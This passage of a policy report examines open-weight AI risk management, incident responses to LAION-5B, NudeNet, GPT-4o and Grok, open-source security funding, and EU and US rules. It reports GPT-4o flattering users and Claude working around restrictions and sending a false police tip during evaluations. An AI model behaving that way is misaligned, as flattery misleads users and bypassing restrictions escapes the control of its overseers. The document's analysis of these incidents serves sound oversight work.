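| Protection after release | Filters, accounts, monitoring and bans | Only what survives in the weights |
| Reasonable decision | Offer the guarded version to the public and a less restricted one to approved security teams | Keep the weights private, give defenders supervised access and test again later |
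| If the decision proves wrong | Restrict or withdraw the model | Warn people and strengthen other defences |

OpenAI and Anthropic take an approach similar to the one in the first column when they require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models. Delaying the open release helps only if something changes in the meantime. For example, maintainers might fix the flaws the model can exploit, or the developer might train a new version with less of the dangerous ability.

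If a rival published a model that completes 58 of the tasks, the marginal risk of the developer's own release would become very small, but the attacks would be no less dangerous.

### What developers disclose

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* sets out 16 unsolved problems in this field and checks what developers say they are doing. Its authors took the ten organisations with the most downloads that had released language models in 2025, and read the documentation for each one's most popular model family. They did the same for six image and video models that people commonly use to make deepfakes. The numbers show how many of these mention each kind of safeguard at all:

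| Safeguard | Language models (of 10) | Image and video models (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing altered versions | 1 | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Tracing | 0 | 0 |

Among the language models, only gpt-oss had reported tests of altered versions. A developer may use a safeguard without writing about it, and a mention doesn't show that the safeguard works. Documentation for six of the language models mentions training data, but some of it describes later safety training rather than the removal of material at the start of training, when removal seems to matter most.

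The download figures date from October 2025, and some developers have since become more open about their precautions. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 was among the models whose documentation mentioned none of the five safeguards. Less than a year later, the company delayed GLM-5.3 for safety testing and explained why. Thinking Machines has published its tests of altered versions of Inkling.

The only disclosures for image and video models came from the developers of FLUX and Wan, who each wrote a few sentences about training data. Yet modified image models are the best-documented case of open weights causing harm. The main experiments on filtering and tampering all used language models, so little of the evidence applies directly to image models.

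## How do open AI projects and platforms respond when harm is found?

When a safeguard fails, the harm continues until somebody notices the problem and can act on it. Researchers have compared hundreds of software repairs, but harmful AI models, datasets and platforms seldom have a clear report date and a corrected version, so most evidence about them comes from individual cases.

The following six are chosen cases, not a sample, so they can't show how open or closed developers behave on average.

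| Case | Who found the problem | How soon somebody acted | Did the remedy reach every copy? | What became public afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B, open dataset, 2023 | A Stanford researcher, after an outsider's tip | LAION withdrew it on the day it heard of the findings and reissued it 255 days later | No, holders of old copies must delete or clean them | Stanford's methods and LAION's account of the cleaning |
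| Stable Diffusion 1.5, open-weight model, 2023 | The same researcher | Runway removed it from Hugging Face 253 days after the Stanford report | No | A short statement about retiring old models |
| NudeNet, open dataset, 2025 | An app developer, by accident | The site that hosted it removed it after a charity's notice; the delay is unknown | No | The charity's findings |
| GPT-4o update, closed model, 2025 | Users and OpenAI's staff | OpenAI changed the model's instructions after 3 days and replaced the model after about 5 | Yes, in ChatGPT | A short statement, then a detailed one |
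| Grok on X, closed model, 2025–26 | Users, researchers and journalists | X set a first limit after 11 days and a stricter one after 16 | No, the separate Grok app reportedly still made such images | X's description of the limits, and outside estimates of the harm |
| False police tip from Claude, closed model, 2026 | Anthropic | About two months to detect and report it | Not applicable, since there was one tip | Anthropic's report in October |

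The response times for GPT-4o and Grok start at the launch of the harmful version, while LAION's starts on the day it heard of Stanford's findings. LAION's same-day withdrawal was therefore not necessarily quicker than OpenAI's five-day response.

### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an open dataset of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. LAION, the German nonprofit that compiled the dataset, did not host the images themselves.

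David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory told Tech Policy Press that work on the dataset began around September 2023. American researchers generally can't view CSAM legally, so Thiel relied on hash matching and related methods, described in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view the material, checked matches. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, Thiel found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them.

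LAION (2024) writes that it learned of the findings from Bloomberg on 19 December 2023, one day before Stanford published them, and withdrew the dataset the same day. It complains that Stanford informed the press first. The complaint is fair, because a private warning could have stopped new downloads weeks sooner.

But LAION had reason to expect the problem. In 2021 its lead engineer wrote in a public chat that there was "no guarantee" its filters had caught every illegal link. 404 Media also describes an August 2022 report on Hugging Face about an entry that seemed to refer to child abuse. One of the dataset's engineers replied seven months later that the link was dead and they had removed it anyway. LAION withdrew the dataset about 16 months after the Hugging Face report, though a single entry could not have revealed the scale of the problem.

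LAION sometimes treated the pictures as somebody else's responsibility. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes a person who found their medical records through the dataset. A LAION author replied that the website hosting the records was responsible. Removing the records from that website would be the better remedy. But LAION could have deleted its link much more easily than a patient could persuade an unknown website to act.

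Cleaning the dataset took until 30 August 2024. The IWF and the Canadian Centre supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared them with hashes it had already computed for the images in the dataset, so nobody had to open a suspicious link. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that experts had confirmed.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the figure covers only material that child-protection organisations had already identified. The hashes were also not perceptual, so they could miss altered copies of known images. Stanford described its own count as a significant undercount for similar reasons.

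Reissuing a cleaned dataset can also expose the links that were removed, because anyone with the old version can compare the two. If LAION had removed only the abuse links, the comparison would have produced a list of them. LAION also removed about 65 million entries that its filters had rated as suspicious, so only about one in 29,000 of the missing links is a match.

While LAION was working on the dataset, Human Rights Watch (2024) also found personal photographs of Australian and Brazilian children in it. These photographs could help models produce convincing fakes of other children. Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links, and LAION removed those too, although it thought many contained nothing private. Stanford and Human Rights Watch were able to search the dataset because LAION had made it public.

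### Copies that the correction missed

LAION could not clean the old copies itself, so it urged people to delete them or remove the suspicious entries, but it can't make anyone do so. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that researchers often keep using withdrawn datasets, even in peer-reviewed papers. It recommends putting a clear warning where people used to download the data, because a researcher who finds only a missing page may never learn why the data was withdrawn.

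Cleaning the data also does not change models already trained on it, so Thiel wanted developers to withdraw the affected models too. One was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway had published. Stanford considered it the most popular model for making explicit images. The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024) reports that the model stayed on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024. Runway removed it days after a Berkeley researcher asked why it was still there, and described the removal as a planned retirement of old models. This made the model harder for newcomers to find, but existing copies still worked.

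Child sexual abuse images in another open dataset, NudeNet, went unnoticed for even longer. Researchers use the dataset to develop software that detects nudity. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports that it contained more than 700,000 images in total and had been available from the file-sharing site Academic Torrents since June 2019. More than 250 academic works had used or cited it.

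An app developer named Russo discovered by accident that the NudeNet dataset contained child sexual abuse images. According to *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, Google suspended Russo's account over images from the dataset, which Russo had believed contained only adults, and rejected two appeals. Russo also contacted the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which found about 680 known or suspected abuse images in the dataset, according to Unpublished's *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images* (2025). Academic Torrents then removed the dataset, more than six years after it first appeared there.

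The many-eyes argument applies poorly to NudeNet. The dataset had many users, but few people can legally examine abuse images, and what happened to Russo is unlikely to encourage others to look. A site that hosts datasets could check new uploads against hash lists of known abuse images before publishing them, instead of relying on users to find such images by chance.

### Changing a model for everyone at once

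OpenAI had much more control over GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in spring 2025. On 24 April it began releasing an update that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. The update flattered people and also encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several training changes that had each looked helpful. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

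Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it to everyone by 25 April. Two days later it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

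ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. None of them had to install anything. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month. If people had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and a warning, but it could not have changed the copies on other people's computers.

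If 1,000 companies use a faulty model through its developer's servers, the developer can correct it for all of them in a day. If each company instead runs its own copy, and a tenth of those still using the old version switch every week, about 350 will still have the faulty model after ten weeks (1,000 × 0.9^10). The weekly rate is invented, but some delay is likely whenever updates are voluntary.

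A software patch may change a few lines and leave a company's own additions alone, but a corrected set of weights is a new model. Companies that have fine-tuned the old one may have to repeat their fine-tuning and testing before they can switch, and people who have built on their versions then have to wait. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few open models, one uncorrected flaw can cause related failures in all of them.

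How well a harmful model can be fixed after release depends on who controls the copies as well as on the licence. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can replace a faulty version for all its customers. But the company can't replace copies that people run themselves, and the tools for tracing models would not find most private copies. A developer can't reverse the decision to publish a model's weights, though it can always open a closed model later.

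Because OpenAI controlled the model centrally, the sycophantic version reached everyone within two days, as quickly as the repair did. Most users had no reason to expect a change because OpenAI hadn't announced it in advance. A company running its own copy of an open model would have kept the old version until it had tested the new one. Voluntary updates can therefore delay repairs, but they also protect users from faulty updates.

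None of the open cases in the table closely matches GPT-4o. The best comparison would be a popular open-weight chatbot whose developer found harmful behaviour, released a fix and measured how many users adopted it.

### Grok's sexualised images

A company that can correct a hosted model quickly may still choose not to. On 29 December 2025, X began letting users alter photographs of real people with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People used the feature to undress women and children in pictures, and Grok posted many of the results publicly.

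The British regulator Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January. On the deadline, X limited image generation to paying users, which reduced access but left the harmful function in place. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later, X announced that Grok would no longer put real people in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. The timing suggests that outside pressure mattered, although it can't show what X would have done without it.

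Even the stricter limit had gaps. X's statement, quoted by Newswav, refers to blocking such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the separate Grok app could still undress real people in pictures. The problem arose in services that xAI controlled, not in copies of the model outside its control.

The British nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced in the first 11 days, and found 101 sexualised images of children. From this, it estimated that Grok had produced about 23,000 such images. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, and any mistakes in judging people's ages would add to the uncertainty.

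The CCDH estimated that there were just over three million sexualised images of all kinds. The New York Times (2026) conservatively counted at least 1.8 million, but it included only images of women, while the CCDH also counted men and children. By either count, a great deal of harm was done in the 11 days before X's first limit.

Changing the model also did not remove the images it had already made. Holyrood reports that 29 of the 101 images of children in the CCDH's sample were still public on 15 January. X could have deleted these posts, but not the copies that people had saved. Harmful output can be as hard to recall as released model weights, whether the model that produced it is open or closed.

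On 14 October 2026, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. The investigation was still open more than nine months after it began.

### Repairs and delays that outsiders can see

Developers of closed models have better controls, but users of an open model don't have to wait for the developer to act. If a hospital's copy of an open model recommends a dangerous dose, the hospital can retrain it, publish the repaired version and describe exactly how to reproduce the fault. A hospital that rents a closed model can add a filter but needs the developer to correct the model itself.

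Outsiders can also keep an old version of an open model for study. OpenAI removed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o from ChatGPT within about a week of its launch, which protected users. But OpenAI never released that version's weights, so independent researchers can't examine what the training changed. They do have OpenAI's explanation, which is unusually detailed. Willison (2025) called the company's first statement "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service failure.

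Closed developers do not always publish this much this quickly. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", although the tip had been marked as spam.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was a quick way to prevent more such incidents in its tests, and Anthropic could do it because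 it controlled the systems involved.

People outside Anthropic would have struggled to notice the delay, because the police who had the tip may not have known that an AI sent it, and Anthropic had the records of the test. If Anthropic had said nothing, the response time might never have become public. Outsiders needed prompt access to information about the incident. Publishing Claude's weights would not have provided it, because weights contain no record of what a model did last July. An open-weight agent on a private computer could have sent the same tip without anyone finding out.

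Grok's failures were easier to study because so many of its images were public. For *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud), the research group AI Forensics examined about 20,000 images posted between 25 December and 1 January. More than half contained people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. This work required access to the platform but not to the model. *Sexualized images on X* (Marsh) reports that X blocked research by the organisation AlgorithmWatch into such images.

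Public access does not guarantee that a problem gets fixed once it is found, either. Google's developers audited LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset, and found pornography and racist slurs. They had used it to train the first Imagen image generator. Google never released that model, but other people could still train models on the dataset until LAION withdrew it together with LAION-5B.

### Safety on Mastodon and Diaspora

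Open social networks have a similar problem with copies. Mastodon is open-source software for running many independent servers that exchange posts. Suppose somebody uploads an abuse image to one server, and followers on 50 others receive it. The first server's administrator can delete the image and ban the uploader, and the software can send the other servers a request to delete the post. But those servers have their own administrators and may hold their own copies, whereas a company such as X can delete a post for all its users from one place.

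Independent administrators can also act without waiting for a company. If one server does nothing about CSAM, others can block it and protect their own members the same day. But the abusive server stays online, and its members can still see the material. Small servers may lack moderators or access to the hash lists that would help them recognise CSAM.

Cramer, Maxam and colleagues, in *An Exploratory Empirical Study of Trust & Safety Engineering*, examined how developers of Mastodon and Diaspora, another open network, deal with user safety. From each project, they selected 30 public discussions about harm between users, such as harassment, spam or the exposure of private posts. The discussions that developers closed had taken 147 days longer to resolve than the average issue, and 38% of the selected discussions were still open.

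These figures may look worse than they are. Cramer and colleagues looked for issues with at least five comments, and disputed proposals probably take longer to resolve. Also, 92% of the safety issues were requests for new features rather than bug reports, and designing an appeals process for banned users takes longer than fixing a broken button. The study doesn't measure how quickly servers remove CSAM, and it includes no closed platforms, so it can't show that open networks respond more slowly than closed ones.

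Of the 22 remedies that developers accepted, 13 dealt with harm after it had happened, and 17 relied on users or moderators. The most common proposal was to improve moderation tools. Developers rejected some other proposals because these would not work across independent servers. Nobody in the 60 discussions mentioned testing whether a change made users safer.

The developers' preference for moderation makes sense when servers have different rules, but it leaves a lot of work to volunteers. A new safety feature helps a server only after its administrator installs the new version. Bluesky's staff, by contrast, can use Osprey to apply a new rule across their service. Osprey is open source too, so a platform can use open tools and still make quick central decisions.

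### What incident databases can show

Incident databases seem like a good place to find a larger sample. The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the press, and groups those about the same event under one number. Its entry for LAION-5B has 18 reports, which include the complaint from August 2022 and the answer from March 2023. A summary might leave out these details. Such databases are useful for finding similar cases and preserving accounts that might otherwise disappear.

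The AI Incident Database's dates are much less useful for measuring response times. Its entry for NudeNet, *Incident 1349*, rests on a single report and is dated 24 October 2025, though the news was already circulating two days earlier. The dataset had been public since June 2019. The entry doesn't date Russo's discovery, the Canadian Centre's notice or the removal, so readers can't use it to calculate how quickly Academic Torrents responded.

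The OECD's AI incident monitor has the same problem with Grok. Its entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), is dated 23 January, 25 days after the feature appeared and nine days after X announced its stricter limits. A researcher who took that as the date of the incident would conclude that X responded nine days before it happened. The entry's text gives the correct period for the harm, but an AI wrote it, so a researcher should check it against the original reports.

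Incident counts, like counts of published software flaws, depend on somebody noticing and reporting the problem. Journalists are more likely to notice a failure in ChatGPT or on X than one in an open model that somebody runs at home. Calculating incident rates would also require knowing how many people use each model, and for what.

A database for comparing response times would need separate dates for the first harm, the first report to the developer, the developer's reply, the first protective step and the full remedy. For open models and datasets, it would also need an estimate of how many downstream users had adopted the correction. Journalists can reconstruct some of the dates, but often only the developer knows when the first report arrived. Even the developer may not know how many faulty copies of an open model are still in use.

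## Who pays for open safety work, and who is legally responsible?

Answering vulnerability reports, cleaning datasets and moderating small servers take work, and most people who benefit don't pay for it. This free-rider problem left the encryption library OpenSSL with little review before Heartbleed.

Suppose 1,000 companies use the imaginary photo library, and a thorough security review of it would cost $200,000. The review would save each company an average of $1,000 in future losses. Together they would gain $1 million, five times the cost, but no company would sensibly spend $200,000 to save $1,000. They could split the bill at $200 each. But a company that refuses gets the same safer library for nothing, and if 900 refuse, the other 100 would have to pay $2,000 each for a benefit of $1,000, so they will probably refuse too.

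A closed vendor can avoid this problem by including the cost of security in its price, although it may not spend that money on security.

### Little money and few people

The Linux Foundation had an income of about $292.2 million in 2024, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, had about $2.4 million, less than 1% as much. The Linux Foundation's income also pays for things like conferences and training, so it doesn't measure what maintainers earn. But the comparison shows how little a project's funding has to do with its importance. Zorz also cites an estimate that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist.

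Open-source maintainers have a growing amount of security work, largely because AI finds so many flaws. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL's team used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives about 70. If each takes an hour, the monthly workload has grown from about a day to almost two working weeks.

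Essential work can also depend on very few people. In *Building Digital Societies as Ecosystems*, Gomez Tejeiro, Chataing and colleagues (2026) studied 464 open-source security projects, using records from October 2001 to May 2022. They sorted the projects and their contributors into 163 communities that mostly work among themselves, then looked for accepted changes that someone from one community had made to another's code. Thirty-six people, 0.34% of the contributors, made half of these changes.

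Most work on security software stays within a community, so this doesn't mean that 36 people do half of all the work. The projects also come from a single curated list, and the data end before AI coding assistants became common. The result is still worrying, because these people connect projects that otherwise have little contact, and more than half of the communities had no active contributor of this kind.

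Such people are also hard to replace. When contributors proposed a change to another community's project, those who already had permission to edit its code had 2.3 times the odds of acceptance and waited 66% less time. Experience in many other communities made no difference. Paying for an expert's time therefore doesn't immediately earn them a particular project's trust, and a one-year grant may run out just as a newcomer becomes useful. Funders also shouldn't press maintainers to grant permissions sooner, since the xz attacker did so much damage by gaining that kind of trust.

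### What each kind of funder pays for

| Source | What it mostly pays for | How long it lasts | What influence the payer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company donations | Salaries, foundation membership, employees' time | Until the company's priorities change | Attention to the features and flaws it cares about |
| Industry coalitions | Finding, sorting and repairing flaws | As long as members think it worthwhile | A say in which components come first, and sometimes earlier repairs |
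| Public funds | Defined maintenance work, sometimes a maintainer's time | The length of a contract, within a government budget | Choice of projects and goals |
| Philanthropy | New organisations, tools and services | Often a few years | Choice of causes, and whether to renew |

Quintin wants companies to give open projects people as well as money, both of which helped in the PHP emergency. Donations are quick to arrange, but a company can stop them just as quickly, and it has little reason to support a component it doesn't use.

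Coalitions can raise much larger sums. Poireault counts five that companies and foundations announced between May and July 2026: Lightwell, Athena, Akrites, NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, and the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, which a Linux Foundation group for the financial industry set up. Lightwell is backed by $5 billion, about 2,100 times the Apache Software Foundation's 2024 income. However, Lightwell sells repairs to subscribers, so this is a business investment rather than a donation to maintainers.

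The coalitions address a real need. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's head of security, says banks told the company that they had used AI to find flaws they weren't equipped to fix. But members will start with the software they run, so a library used mostly by charities and schools may have to wait. None of the five coalitions is a year old, so it's too early to tell whether members will keep paying once the alarm over AI has faded.

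Governments can support components that no single company has enough reason to fund. The best-known example is Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund and pays developers to improve and maintain widely used open software. In 2023 it committed €1 million to GNOME for agreed work, including better accessibility. Three years later GNOME still relied on one person to track its security reports. The grant wasn't meant to solve that problem, but a large sum for defined improvements can leave a project's routine work just as fragile.

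In July 2026, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure and get the flaws patched. The White House says the programme will use the government's "existing authorities and resources", so it may organise the work better without bringing maintainers much new money.

Philanthropy can pay for safety work that has no obvious customer, but services that depend on grants are at risk when the grants end. IFTAS (Independent Federated Trust and Safety), a nonprofit that supports the volunteers who moderate Mastodon and similar networks, developed a service to detect and report CSAM for small servers. In early 2025 it shut down that service and others because it couldn't find enough money to run them.

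ROOST launched at about the same time with at least $27 million. The two organisations' different work may partly explain their different fortunes. ROOST mainly builds tools, which other people can copy for almost nothing once they are finished. IFTAS ran a service, which needed computers and trained staff every month. Publishing the code would not have replaced that service, because a server's volunteers would still have needed access to hash lists and someone to deal with the matches. Funders who help launch services should also budget for running them.

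### Should the public pay for open AI?

AI makes the funding problem harder because the work costs more. *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* (2026), by Joshua Tan, Nicholas Vincent and others, argues that open models are often less safe than closed ones partly because nobody pays for their safety. A volunteer can write a software patch on a laptop in an evening. Red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, takes computing power and specialists, and monitoring has to continue for as long as people use the model. Volunteer communities and underfunded organisations can't reliably provide red-teaming or monitoring.

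Paying for tests after a release would also be too late to influence some decisions. Developers determine much of a model's safety when they choose its training data, and outsiders who receive only the weights can't revisit those choices cheaply. Joshua Tan and colleagues therefore want governments to fund every stage of open models, from the data to the servers that run them, and to put publicly accountable institutions in charge. They also suggest making access for independent auditors a condition of funding. Today a company can withdraw such access, and auditors often can't tell whether the model they are testing is the one customers use.

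Governments already pay for some open AI. OpenEuroLLM, a project of 20 European institutions, has access to more than 10 million hours of chip time on public supercomputers. Joshua Tan and colleagues support public funding for AI, and several of them work for organisations that promote or receive it. They still admit that OpenEuroLLM's models so far are "unremarkable" beside the leading open-weight families, and that earlier European projects split public resources so thinly that none could train a frontier model.

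Public money doesn't automatically pay for safety either. LAION trained models on public supercomputers, but its best-known dataset contained links to child sexual abuse images. Requiring LAION to check the links against hash lists first would probably have done more good than giving it extra computing power.

The main objection is that a project's funder may capture it. A ministry could favour national companies, discourage research that embarrasses the government, or drop the project after an election. Joshua Tan and colleagues reply that public institutions produced GPS and the internet, and that bodies such as CERN, the European physics laboratory, show how to resist capture. These examples show that public projects can succeed, but not which rules prevent capture. Governments also have more political reason to interfere with a language model than with a particle accelerator.

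The objection applies to private funders too. Companies can stop publishing weights or add restrictions at any time, and Joshua Tan and colleagues cite a report that Llama 4 would be Meta's last open Llama release. A project is safer if it has several funders and can survive losing any one of them than if it depends on a single ministry or company. The funders could also agree in advance to publish all test results, including bad ones.

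### The Cyber Resilience Act

A law can also address the free-rider problem by making companies responsible for the free components in the products they sell. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) does this for products with digital elements, from baby monitors to office software. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, usually the company that sells the product under its own name.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaws in their products that they learn attackers are using. For a flaw, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Severe incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. According to the European Commission's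 *Cyber Resilience Act*, the manufacturer reports once, through a single platform, to a national security response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also tell affected users.

The other main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to take reasonable care when choosing components, including free ones, and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open component will have to tell its maintainer, repair its own product and share any fix it has written. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

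Volunteers who contribute code to a project that isn't their responsibility have no duties under the CRA, which generally doesn't cover free software that its developers don't earn money from. The CRA also creates a category between volunteers and manufacturers for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open software intended for commercial use. Stewards will need a documented security policy and must cooperate with the authorities. They will also have to report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development. Authorities can't fine stewards for any breach.

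Official and community guides give different impressions of when stewards must start reporting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists stewards beside manufacturers without giving them a later date, while OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) says stewards' duties begin in December 2027. The law supports OpenSSF's date, because the article on manufacturers' reports already applies but the separate article that extends it to stewards does not.

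It is also unclear whether a company that sells one edition of a program and gives away another can be the steward of the free one. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, notes that the English text defines a steward as an organisation "other than a manufacturer", while the French says "other than *the* manufacturer". Read literally, the English version prevents a manufacturer of any product from being a steward, while the French prevents it only for the same product. The Commission's guidance of July 2026 is more generous than both, letting one company be the manufacturer of the paid edition and the steward of the free one. But a court could disagree, because the guidance is non-binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

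### One flaw in a volunteer's library

Suppose a company sells digital photo frames in the EU, and each frame contains the imaginary photo library. Volunteers maintain the library, and a foundation supports them. At 9 a.m. on 1 December 2026, the company learns that attackers are using a flaw in the library to take over the frames.

The company has to send the early warning by 9 a.m. on 2 December and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on 4 December. If it releases an update on 10 December, the final report is due by 24 December. It can't pass these duties to the volunteers, even though they wrote the faulty code. The same flaw in December 2027 would bring further duties:

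| Who | Duties on 1 December 2026 | Duties from 11 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Company that sells the frames | Report the attacks and tell affected users | Also tell the maintainers, repair the frames and share any fix it writes |
| Volunteer maintainers | None | None |
| Foundation, as steward | None | Keep a security policy, cooperate with authorities, and report exploited flaws if it takes part in development |
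| Website that only hosts the code | None | None |

The CRA requires the company to tell the authorities about the attack within a day, but until December 2027 the company does not have to tell the volunteers who could fix the library. A sensible company would tell them anyway, and OpenSSF expects manufacturers to ask projects for help. The volunteers may refuse, and the company then has to find another way to protect its customers.

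Even after 2027, the new repair duties won't cover frames already on the market by then unless the company substantially modifies them, although it must still report attacks on them. Fermigier explains that the company has nothing to report if the frames contain the library but can never run the faulty part. It also doesn't have to report flaws that nobody is exploiting, which include most of those AI has found so far.

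Customers who suffer harm may have a separate claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, even if they were not at fault. Failing to supply security updates can make a product defective. The rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and exclude free software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity. A customer could therefore claim against the company that sold the frame, but not against the volunteers.

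None of this pays the volunteers. The duty to share fixes will give them some useful code, but if 500 manufacturers use the library, the volunteers could also receive 500 reports of the same flaw. The CRA allows for one promising remedy, a voluntary scheme for certifying the security of open components. Manufacturers could split the cost of one assessment of the photo library instead of each checking it alone. If a separate check costs $5,000, a shared $200,000 review becomes cheaper once 41 companies join. Fermigier notes that the scheme does not exist yet and that it is still unclear who will pay maintainers.

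### Where the AI Act's exemption ends

The CRA covers cybersecurity, so it would not require a company to report that its chatbot had recommended a dangerous dose unless an attacker was involved. The EU's AI Act covers more of the harms that models cause, but it partially exempts open-source developers.

Developers of general-purpose AI models must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for the companies that build on their models. Article 53 exempts developers from this if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. They still need a policy for respecting copyright and a public summary of the training data. Publishing the weights alone is not enough for the exemption, and Amazon's Ergo would probably not qualify because of the restrictions in its licence.

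The exemption from documentation ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are free to download. Small research models are far below this threshold. If eight chips each perform 2 × 10^15 calculations a second, a day's training of the smallest Olmicro model takes about 1.4 × 10^21 calculations, roughly one seven-thousandth of the threshold.

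The amount of computation is easy to check but only a rough measure of danger. The image models that offenders modify to produce CSAM can be far smaller than a leading language model. The exemption for open-source AI systems, as distinct from the models inside them, also ends if someone puts the system to a use that the Act prohibits or classes as high-risk, or if the system falls under the Act's transparency rules, such as those on deepfakes. Responsibility therefore depends on how the system is used as well as on the size of the model.

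Someone who alters a model may have none of a developer's legal duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less than that, so the AI Act's rules for model developers offer little protection against people who do it, though those people may still be breaking criminal law.

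### The US House proposals on Chinese models

In the United States, the latest dispute is about where open models come from. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, capable and easy to adapt.

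The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. These are recommendations, so companies can still use the models unless another rule or contract prevents it.

The worry about dependence is reasonable, since a company that has fine-tuned a model and built products on it can't easily switch. Running the weights on its own machines keeps its data away from the developer, but doesn't rule out harmful behaviour trained into the model. American weights released without their training data carry the same risk. A rule based on what developers disclose and what independent tests find would therefore address that risk more directly than one based on nationality.

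A ban could also take away tools that defenders use, such as GLM 5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. An operator of sensitive infrastructure investigating a similar break-in would then need an equally capable American model ready to run on its own machines, and somebody would have to pay to develop and maintain it.
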